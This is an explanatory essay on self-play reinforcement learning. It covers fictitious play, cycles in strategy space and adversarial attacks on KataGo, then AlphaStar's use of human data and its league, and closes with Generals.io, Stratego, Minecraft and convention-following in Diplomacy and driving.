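Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, reduces the problem of cycling by having the learner respond to the whole history of play. Suppose a game of rock-paper-scissors starts with one rock in the history, and the learner changes its move only when another would do strictly better against everything so far. It plays paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. The learner still cycles, but each run is a smaller share of the history, and the overall mix gradually approaches one third of each move. Wang,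 Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Practical systems use part of this idea. AlphaGo played against earlier versions of itself, and AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games. But neither responded to its whole history, so the theorem does not explain why AlphaGo Zero improved so smoothly.

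Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation based on the games themselves. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at intermediate skill and narrows towards the best play.

In the simplest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' model, strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose the learner keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all. If its opponents include a whole layer, the new strategy has to come from a higher one. The researchers prove that this process converges as long as there are enough opponents to cover the layers the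 learner has to pass through. A learner that starts higher up, because of tree search or human data, needs fewer opponents.

They also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then look up in a table who is supposed to win and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Nobody would play this way, so the proof gives little indication of how often a real learner would get stuck.

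Their experiments are more relevant. For each of several games, they built about a thousand players from search programs of varying strength, then tested a simple learning rule with different numbers of opponents. With few opponents, the learner kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical number, it reached the best strategies in almost every experiment on games that people play. In a purely cyclic artificial game, no number of opponents was enough. The experiments covered only small samples of each game's strategies, and those on Go used a three-by-three board. There is also no practical way to calculate how many opponents a full-sized game requires.

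Cycles have also appeared in real self-play. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), found one among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

### An equilibrium is not a complete education

Even if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the player may not have found every good strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, even someone who always plays rock, whom a better-informed player could beat every round.

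In Go, an equilibrium player needs just one adequate reply to whatever its opponent does. It doesn't have to know every other opening that would work as well, and it can misjudge positions that its own moves never allow. A reward for winning gives it no reason to learn more. (Zero-sum games also have the advantage that any equilibrium strategy is as safe as any other, which is not true when success depends on matching a partner's conventions.)

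Balduzzi and colleagues aim for a collection of players that together cover all the strategies that matter to the outcome. Their algorithm encourages each player to build on its strengths against the opponents it can beat and ignore its weaknesses. In two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, it produced a stronger collection than self-play and the other methods they tried.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

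Wang and colleagues tested whether self-play had brought a superhuman Go program close to an unbeatable strategy. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and still rewarded it for winning. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could make only legal moves.

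Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The second adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, yet the adversary won 97% of games against it at that setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

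The results form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and even human amateurs beat the adversary. This fits poorly with the spinning-top account, which would place KataGo near the narrow end, though the account predicts fewer cycles among strong players rather than none, and even a superhuman player may be far from perfect. Still, strength against ordinary opponents is a poor measure of how close a program is to an equilibrium.

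A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. This made the original attack almost useless, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

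| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
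| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and faced different amounts of search. The defences did provide some protection, since the new attacker won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

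Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort. But each defence failed against slightly different rings, which people handle just as easily. Since a transformer had the same weakness, they consider self-play a likely cause. A learner that only plays an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

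### Keeping the reward and changing the games

If the reward for winning caused these failures, changing only the games should not fix them. A chess experiment came close to testing this directly. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected positions that people can solve but chess programs often misjudge. One set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, included positions that look lost but are draws. In Penrose's original position, White can draw by keeping the king on white squares, but AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White and its search predicted a loss.

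AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of the Penrose set and 11.76% of a second set of longer puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues then trained a version that could begin self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions or changing the reward. The new version solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the longer puzzles. Starting some games partway through the longer puzzles and making move choices more random raised the second figure to 94.11%.

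The reward had therefore been adequate for learning these positions, which ordinary self-play had rarely or never reached. But this version had practised on the test positions. When Zahavy and colleagues held back a random part of the Penrose set from training, the program solved 88.24% of that part. When they trained it on one kind of Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved 11.76%. Practice carried over to similar positions but not to a different kind, much as KataGo's training on rings did not prepare it for new variations.

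Someone has to know about a weakness before they can start games from it. Zahavy and colleagues also tried to get more varied games without choosing positions. They trained a team of ten players that shared one network, with an extra input that selected the player. Nine received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The bonus fell to zero once the difference reached a set size, so that training could then focus on winning. The tenth received only the ordinary reward. In total, the team played as many games as a standard AlphaZero.

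The tenth player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, although it had the same reward and the team had split the training between ten players. Its teammates had probably given it more varied opponents and training data. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. That figure somewhat overstates the lead, because the choice relied on earlier results against the same opponent from the same opening. The team also solved more puzzles in most of the tests, with the largest gains on a set that chess enthusiasts had collected to challenge computers. Often one of its players found a solution, but the method for choosing between players did not select it.

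Missing experience explains most of the failure on the chess puzzles. The Go results are harder to explain this way, because KataGo's networks were trained on ring positions, and in the nine-round defence 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker. The networks still failed on new variations, so part of the problem is how they generalise from their training games.

The reward itself is not at fault in Go either. Each time KataGo loses a ring it loses the game and scores −1, so the reward ranks avoiding the trap above falling into it. What a reward for winning leaves open is the choice of opponent. The return in self-play is an average over games against copies of the learner, whereas an unbeatable player has to do well against the opponent that is worst for it:

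$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[z \mid \pi \text{ plays } \mu\right]$$

Here μ ranges over all possible opponents. This goal is just as clearly specified as winning against a copy, and at an equilibrium the same strategy achieves both. KataGo had not reached an equilibrium, so its weakness is a search limit. One possible remedy is training against a wider range of opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a league of them.

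## Human data as a starting point: StarCraft and later tests

AlphaStar's designers gave it a wider range of opponents, but they did not think opponents alone would be enough. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post on the finished program, says a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies for StarCraft II without some prior knowledge. AlphaStar got that knowledge from human games. If DeepMind was right, a system can have a clear reward for winning and still be unable to learn a game in practice. However, a system that has to stay close to human play could miss strategies people have never tried.

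### Why StarCraft is hard to explore

StarCraft II players gather resources, construct buildings, produce units and fight in real time. Each player sees only the area around their own forces, and a player who loses every building loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about $10^{26}$. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. AlphaStar received its reward for the result only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

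Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it uses them clumsily and loses more often, so training makes it build them less often. To learn how good aircraft can be, it would have to build them and then use them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation. Vinyals and colleagues gave this as their reason for using human data.

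This is a local optimum like leaving the corridor early, but self-play can make it harder to escape as training goes on. At first the policy handles every kind of unit badly, so trying aircraft barely lowers its chance of winning. Later it plays against copies of itself that are good with ground units, and a clumsy air attack nearly always fails. DeepMind describes a vicious cycle in which the agent practises the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the ones it neglects look worse and worse.

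One side experiment fits this account. The team limited how many actions AlphaStar could take, to keep it comparable with human players. Raising the limit made the trained agent weaker, possibly because more of its training went into refining its control of units and less into learning varied strategies.

### Three uses of human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting imitation policy played better than 84% of people on the game's official server. Reinforcement learning then used human data in three ways:

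1. **Starting point.** Each agent began with the weights of the imitation policy.
2. **Penalty.** Throughout training, an agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy.
3. **Strategy rewards.** In some games, the agent received a summary of a randomly chosen human game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player had made. It earned extra reward for following that plan. In other games it was free to choose its own strategy, as it was when it played against people.

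Starting from human data affects only the search, because the agent still maximises the same reward. The penalty and the strategy rewards change what it maximises.

A simplified example shows what such a penalty does. Suppose an agent chooses one strategy $a$ for each game, $v(a)$ is the strategy's average result on the scale from −1 to +1, and $h(a)$ is how often the imitation policy chooses it. In a common form of the penalty, the agent maximises

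$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

where β sets how much the penalty counts. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a) \propto h(a)\,e^{v(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the imitation policy uses ground units in 90% of games and aircraft in 10%. The agent breaks even with ground units but wins only 30% of games with aircraft, so aircraft earn an average reward of −0.4. Without the penalty, training would drive the share of games with aircraft towards zero. With β = 0.2, the agent still uses them in about 1.5% of games, so it keeps practising with them. If practice raises its win rate with aircraft to 70%, their share rises to 45%.

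### What happened without human games

To measure the value of each use of human data, the team trained reduced versions of AlphaStar and rated them against a fixed set of opponents.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy rewards | 1,540 |

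On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. The version without human data had therefore barely learned to play, rather than becoming a strong ground player that overlooked aircraft. Its low score is better evidence that a sparse reward makes it hard to start learning than that agents get stuck in local optima.

The versions that began with imitation are more relevant to the argument about aircraft. Reinforcement learning from a human starting point gained only 84 points over imitation, and adding the penalty gained another 380. Apparently, starting with a range of human strategies was not enough, and the agent also needed an incentive to keep using them while it learned.

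These experiments covered one map and one match-up, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. They stopped at $10^{10}$ steps. At the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that is a little over two days of training for one agent, whereas the agents that played people trained for 44 days. The comparison shows that learning without human data failed within that many steps, but not whether the same method would have succeeded with twenty or a thousand times as much experience. DeepMind's "almost no chance" is therefore a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

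### The league

DeepMind compares the league to a player who practises with friends. A good practice partner doesn't try to beat everyone, only to expose the player's weaknesses. The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** trained to beat everyone, including themselves and all earlier players.
- **Main exploiters** trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against all earlier players to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

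The team regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as new players, almost 900 in total. It also periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation policy so they would look for new attacks.

Fictitious play, which responds equally to every past opponent, wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar's designers instead chose an opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with a probability proportional to

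$$\left(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)\right)^p$$

If $p = 2$ and the agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, it plays about 1% of its games against the easiest, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. This brings training closer to the goal of doing well against the hardest possible opponent, because the agent keeps practicing against a rare but effective counter-strategy even when its average win rate is high.

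In the reduced set-up, fictitious play reached an Elo rating of 1,143 and the prioritised version 1,273. Plain self-play reached 1,519, and an even mix of self-play and prioritised opponents reached 1,540. Plain self-play was rated almost as high as the mix, but it forgot more. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Adding main exploiters raised the Elo rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These gains are substantial but much smaller than the gain from human data at the same budget.

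The finished league also contained rock-paper-scissors cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone.

AlphaStar's final agents reached ratings of 6,275 for the Protoss race, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, placing them above 99.8% of ranked players. They played anonymously against opponents chosen by the server, so the ratings do not measure how well they would hold up against someone who could study them over many games.

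### Whether AlphaStar lacked a kind of reasoning

Days after the paper came out, a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AlphaStar*, called the result impressive as reinforcement learning but not as progress towards general intelligence. According to the post, AlphaStar had a few solid plans for each race and carried them out extremely well, but it adapted poorly to its opponent. Good players scout the opponent's base and change their plans in response. AlphaStar did this badly, and its late game was weak.

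The post attributes these faults to a kind of reasoning that AlphaStar lacked. A person can think, "if I did this, they could do that, so I'd better do something else." AlphaStar's training instead replaced agents that lost to a strategy with agents that did not. Exploring strategies this way might take more computing power than even DeepMind could supply to cover as many as people do. In one example, AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its factories. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately began to rebuild it in the same place.

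Other contributors to the forum replied that causal reasoning is a type of computation, and that a large enough network could learn it like any other. AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go at a professional level without search, even in positions that did not come up in training, so it must have learned more than a list of responses. On this view, StarCraft only requires a larger network and more training than Go. AlphaStar used only 55 million weights when it played.

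The post also offers a second explanation, which does not assume that AlphaStar lacked some faculty. Its Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against a Zerg player who prepared for a long game. Any learner with that experience would probably play the late game badly, whatever kind of reasoning it could do, just as KataGo misjudged rings of stones. The trapped units are better evidence for the post's main claim because no opponent was involved in that mistake, but the version that played that game was only 27 days into training.

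Neither explanation implies that the reward for winning was wrong. A player that scouts well and has a good late game wins more often, so it already earns more reward. The disagreement is about whether this kind of training could produce such a player with a realistic amount of compute. DeepMind did not later test this in StarCraft with a much larger network.

### Generals.io with and without human games

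Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players spread across the map, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. As in StarCraft, each player sees only the area around their territory, and an early advantage can grow over hundreds of turns.

Like AlphaStar, the agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) started from human data. Straka and Schmid trained a network to imitate 16,320 games involving strong players, then improved it through self-play. The self-play agent beat the imitation agent in about 69% of games, but it had become so aggressive that experienced players could hold off its attacks and win. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, calls this a local optimum. Starting from human data did not prevent a local optimum here either, which is consistent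 with the small gain it brought AlphaStar.

Straka and Schmid escaped it by adding potential-based shaping rewards for having more land, troops and castles than the opponent. The new agent won 71.9% of games against the one trained without these rewards. Such rewards don't change which policy is best, but they can change which policy an agent learns in limited training, and Straka found that different weights produced visibly different styles of play. After further training against a small pool of its past versions, the agent ranked among the top 25 players, but it won only about 10% of its games against the top five.

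The next version dropped the shaping, human games and pool of past opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights, always against its current self, with a reward based only on winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics processors and covered about 40 billion game turns, based on the training settings.

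This agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public server. It won 189 games to 67 against the player whom the community considers the best of all time, and 32 to 18 against the other leading player. It beat the 2025 agent 22 to 1, and a connection failure caused the one loss.

It did need help to get started. On a full-sized map the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent moving at random almost never captures the opposing general. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart. Each time the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a random player, they increased the distance, until it reached 17 to 28 cells. This works for the same reason as starting some attempts near the end of the corridor. They also gave the network a hand-made memory of what it had seen, such as the last known position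 of enemy troops. They did not suggest a strategy, but the memory is some prior knowledge in DeepMind's sense.

They also left out discounting. Straka explains that discounting makes a losing agent stall to delay the −1 instead of gambling on a comeback, and makes a winning agent take risks to collect the +1 sooner.

To see how much the missing shaping rewards mattered, the team trained four pairs of smaller agents, with one agent in each pair receiving the rewards and the other not. The shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48. By then two pairs were level, and the shaped agents in the other two led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training, but they did not run this comparison at the scale of the final agent.

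The Generals.io agent also bears on the LessWrong dispute. One part of its network seems to track where the hidden enemy general could be. After the first contact with the enemy but before the agent had seen the general, that part focused on the correct three-by-three block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. It was within one block on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing. The agent learned this from winning and losing, without a search procedure or a separate reasoning module. This makes it more plausible that such training can produce the kind of inference scouting requires, though the measurements don't prove that the agent used this estimate to choose its moves.

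Generals.io is much easier to explore than StarCraft. Its agent chooses from at most 4,761 options per turn, many of them illegal, while a single step in StarCraft offers about as many options as there are possible sequences of seven turns in Generals.io. A Generals.io beginner can also win by stumbling onto a nearby base, but a StarCraft beginner has to gather resources, produce an army and destroy every enemy building. Moving StarCraft's bases closer together would remove only part of that difficulty. The result shows that hidden information, long games and a reward only at the end do not together make training on human games necessary. Because StarCraft is harder to explore, it does not refute DeepMind's statement about that game.

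### Stratego and Minecraft

Stratego also combines hidden information with long games. Each player has 40 pieces, whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of $10^{535}$ possible states, compared with the $10^{1685}$ that Plaat cites for StarCraft. In 2022, a self-play system called DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on the largest online Stratego platform, according to DeepMind (2022).

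*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system that played well beyond the level of the best humans at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, after 163 million games of self-play. DeepNash played about 34 times as many games in training, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). A second network in Ataraxos estimated the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces so that the system could search through likely positions before moving.

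Ataraxos partly supports both sides of the LessWrong dispute. Self-play taught it to handle hidden information extremely well, but its designers also built in a procedure for considering the possible consequences of each move. The game has $10^{535}$ states, far more than anyone could visit, so the number of states appears to be a poor guide to whether a game needs human data.

Minecraft tests exploration in a different way, because collecting a diamond requires a long sequence of preparations and no opponent adjusts to the player's level. Early work on the game drew on human play. OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), released in 2022, included recordings of people playing, along with their keyboard and mouse actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to improve its policy. It was the first algorithm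 to collect diamonds from scratch, meaning without human data. This result shows that human play was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a reward for the diamond alone would have been enough.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never practised in the real game. As Murphy describes it, the system learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of the VPT recordings. Its policy first imitated the human players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the simulation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds by learning only from recorded data. Recordings of human play can therefore teach a system how the game world works as well as what to do in it. But the simulation has a short memory and often gets the player's inventory wrong, and practice inside it cannot correct mistakes about parts of the game that the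 recordings rarely show.

### Human data as a ceiling

The penalty formula also shows how human data could limit what a system finds. Suppose an unknown strategy would win 70% of games, but the imitation policy would choose it only once in a million. The best policy under the penalty chooses it about once in 120,000 games when β = 0.2, and almost every time when β = 0.02. The strength of this limit therefore depends on the penalty's weight, which a designer could reduce as training proceeds. But even with a small β, the learner has to come across the strategy before it can learn its value.

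AlphaStar shows some signs of this restraint. Its interface let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it did not seem to exploit the advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data. The restraint was welcome in their case because they wanted a fair match.

Even with the penalty, AlphaStar learned to do more than copy. Its average rating rose from 3,699 with imitation alone to about 6,050. The professional player Diego Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, also saw it develop its own strategies, though he could still spot weaknesses.

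AlphaStar's final rating is also inconclusive evidence of a ceiling. The games used to refine the imitation policy came from players rated above 6,200, so AlphaStar ended up at roughly the level of the best play it had learned from. A ceiling would produce that result, but so would stopping training early. The main agents improved steadily throughout the 44 days of training, which suggests they had not yet reached a limit.

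In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat a similar program that had started from human games, and in Generals.io the agent without human data beat its predecessor almost every time. But the newer Generals.io agent also had a different type of network, a much faster simulator and hundreds of times as much experience. Most of the earlier agent's network was also not updated after imitation training, because Straka found that updating all of it during self-play was slow and barely helped. Straka attributes the earlier agent's limits to a lack of experience, and sees the human games as a way of coping with that lack.

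A direct test would train two versions of the same system for long enough to become superhuman, keeping the penalty in one and removing it partway through in the other. Neither the StarCraft nor the Generals.io project ran that comparison. So far, the evidence that human data helps when training is limited is much stronger than the evidence that it holds a system back when training is extensive.

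### Using human games only as starting positions

Human data does not have to tell a system what to do. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, propose starting some self-play games from situations that people have reached. If $d_0$ is the game's normal distribution of starting positions and $d_D$ is a random draw from the recorded ones, each training game starts from

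$$(1-\beta)\,d_0 + \beta\,d_D$$

where β is now the share of games that begin from a recording. In StarCraft, an agent could begin with a fleet of aircraft already built and learn to use it, without first having to discover how to build one. It would pay no penalty for using the fleet differently from a human player. The recordings would still need to include a fleet, or something from which self-play could discover one.

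So far Lanier and colleagues have tested this only in small games, using recordings made by a script rather than by people. They made two simple card games hard to explore by requiring an agent to walk across a grid to a card's square before playing that card. The agent had exactly as many steps as it needed, so a single wrong step forfeited the game. The script always walked correctly but chose its cards at random, so its games contained no good strategy to copy.

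They measured exploitability, the average amount that the best possible opponent could gain, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the bidding game Goofspiel, when each walk took 20 steps, the exploitability of ordinary self-play stayed at about 6, so it had learned nothing useful. With recorded starting positions, exploitability kept falling. The reward and the learning algorithm were the same in both cases, so a search limit caused ordinary self-play to fail.

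Recorded positions can also mislead a learner when a game has hidden information. For example, suppose a poker player must pay 1 to call a bet and wins 3 if the bet is a bluff. If half the bets in the recordings are bluffs, a learner that starts from those positions finds that calling gains 1 on average. Against an opponent for whom only 10% of bets are bluffs, calling loses 0.6 on average. The learner calls too often because it overestimates how likely a bet is to be a bluff, even though the reward is correct and it never imitated anyone.

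Lanier and colleagues built a game to expose this problem. When every training game began from a recorded position, exploitability stayed above 0.7. They then started half the games normally and told the agent which games those were. The agent could learn skills from the recorded positions while forming its beliefs about the opponent from the normal games, which removed most of the error.

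## Human data where success depends on other people's conventions

AlphaStar's designers used human games to find strong play sooner, and later systems for Generals.io and Stratego reached a superhuman level without human games. Human data has a different use when a system has to work with people. Training can produce a policy that is optimal under the reward but still fails because people solve the same problem another way.

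### Which side of the road

Suppose two cars meet on a road, and each driver keeps either left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and each earns 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each earns 0. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, because neither driver gains by switching alone. Under either convention, both drivers earn the highest possible return.

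Suppose a policy keeps right with probability $p$ and trains with copies of itself. Keeping right earns an average reward of $p$ and keeping left earns $1-p$, so training makes the more common choice even more common. A policy that starts at $p = 0.55$ ends up always keeping right, and one that starts at $0.45$ ends up always keeping left. An untrained policy starts near $0.5$, so which side it learns to keep to depends on chance. If it learns to keep left and people keep right, it collides with all of them despite its perfect score in training.

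More self-play does not help, because playing with copies of itself does not show the agent which side of the road people drive on. That is one bit of information, which the agent could get from seeing a single oncoming car. Game theorists call the general problem equilibrium selection, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the main issues in training several agents together.

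### Why Go does not have this problem

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which equilibrium the opponent has learned. If $v$ is the value of the game to the learner, an equilibrium strategy $\pi^*$ guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid \pi^* \text{ plays } \mu] \ge v \quad \text{for every opponent } \mu$$

At the equilibrium, the opponent is already making its best reply to $\pi^*$. Any other reply earns the opponent the same or less, and whatever the opponent loses, the learner gains, so an opponent with unfamiliar habits can't leave the learner worse off.

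Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that when a game involves cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. On the road, for example, a driver who departs from the convention hurts both cars. The paper's clearest example is language, since agents that learned to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not use English. Self-play also lacks this guarantee in zero-sum games with three or more players, because one player's mistake can benefit a second player at the expense of a third.

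### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. In the no-press version they cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

For example, two players allied against a third have to decide which one attacks and which supports the attack. The support works only if it matches the attack exactly. Either arrangement can be stable, but a player who follows one among players used to the other will do badly.

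In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games or shaping rewards. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. An opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games, so its play was still some way from an equilibrium, but it was clearly superhuman in a game that often offers more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn.

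The team then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of the other, so equally good players would average 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
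| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot's 1.1% could simply mean that DORA is the stronger player. The two DORA runs are better evidence of incompatible conventions, because they used the same algorithm and reward with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

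Starting from human games helped a lot against SearchBot, but the agent did best only when the human-trained policy stayed fixed as the source of candidate moves and training stopped early. Otherwise, self-play gradually moved the agent away from human conventions.

### A penalty for leaving human play

To prevent this drift, the 2022 paper gave each player $i$ the objective

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

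This has the same form as the penalty in the StarCraft example, with λ in place of β. Here $u_i$ is the expected reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from $\tau_i$, a policy trained to imitate people. As λ increases, the agent shifts from mostly maximising reward to mostly imitating people. AlphaStar's penalty was meant to help the agent explore, whereas the penalty in Diplomacy gives the agent information about what other players are likely to do.

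In the road example, suppose the imitation policy keeps right 90% of the time. Without a penalty, self-play reaches the human convention only if $p$ starts above 0.5. With λ = 0.1, it does so from any start above about 0.36. With λ = 0.2, it does so from any start, and the final policy keeps right more than 99.9% of the time, so the penalty leads training to the human convention without passing on most of the imitation policy's mistakes. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes a similar effect in an earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, which combined self-play with a set of example inputs and outputs. The examples enlarge the set of starting points from which training reaches the existing convention (its "basin of attraction").

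Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of an agent, Diplodocus, with this penalty. During planning, the agent drew a separate random λ for each player, to represent a mixture of people who play by habit and people who calculate more carefully. It then chose its own moves with a very small λ, $10^{-4}$ after the first turn. It therefore predicted fairly human play from the others, while the penalty barely restricted it from maximising its own reward.

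In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six human players. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%, slightly below an equal share. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The standard errors were about four percentage points for Diplodocus, so the tournament does not establish that it is better than the best human players. The tournament also does not clearly separate Diplodocus from the best-reply agent, which had learned to play its best reply to the imitation policy and averaged 23%. The difference was clearer against a mixed group of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and the best-reply agent scored 18%. One likely reason is that the best-reply agent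 learned in part to exploit bad mistakes that the imitation policy makes more often than people do.

### Driving without human data

Driving is a more practical test because cars share the road with people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, using no recordings of human driving. After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, it beat the best specialised systems on three simulated driving benchmarks. In traffic made up entirely of its own copies, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

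But the designers had supplied several human conventions themselves. The map gave each lane a direction and the reward favoured driving in that direction, so the policy did not have to work out which side of the road to use. This probably also explains how the policy coped with a benchmark that includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Other parts of the reward covered conventions such as staying in the centre of the lane and stopping at red lights.

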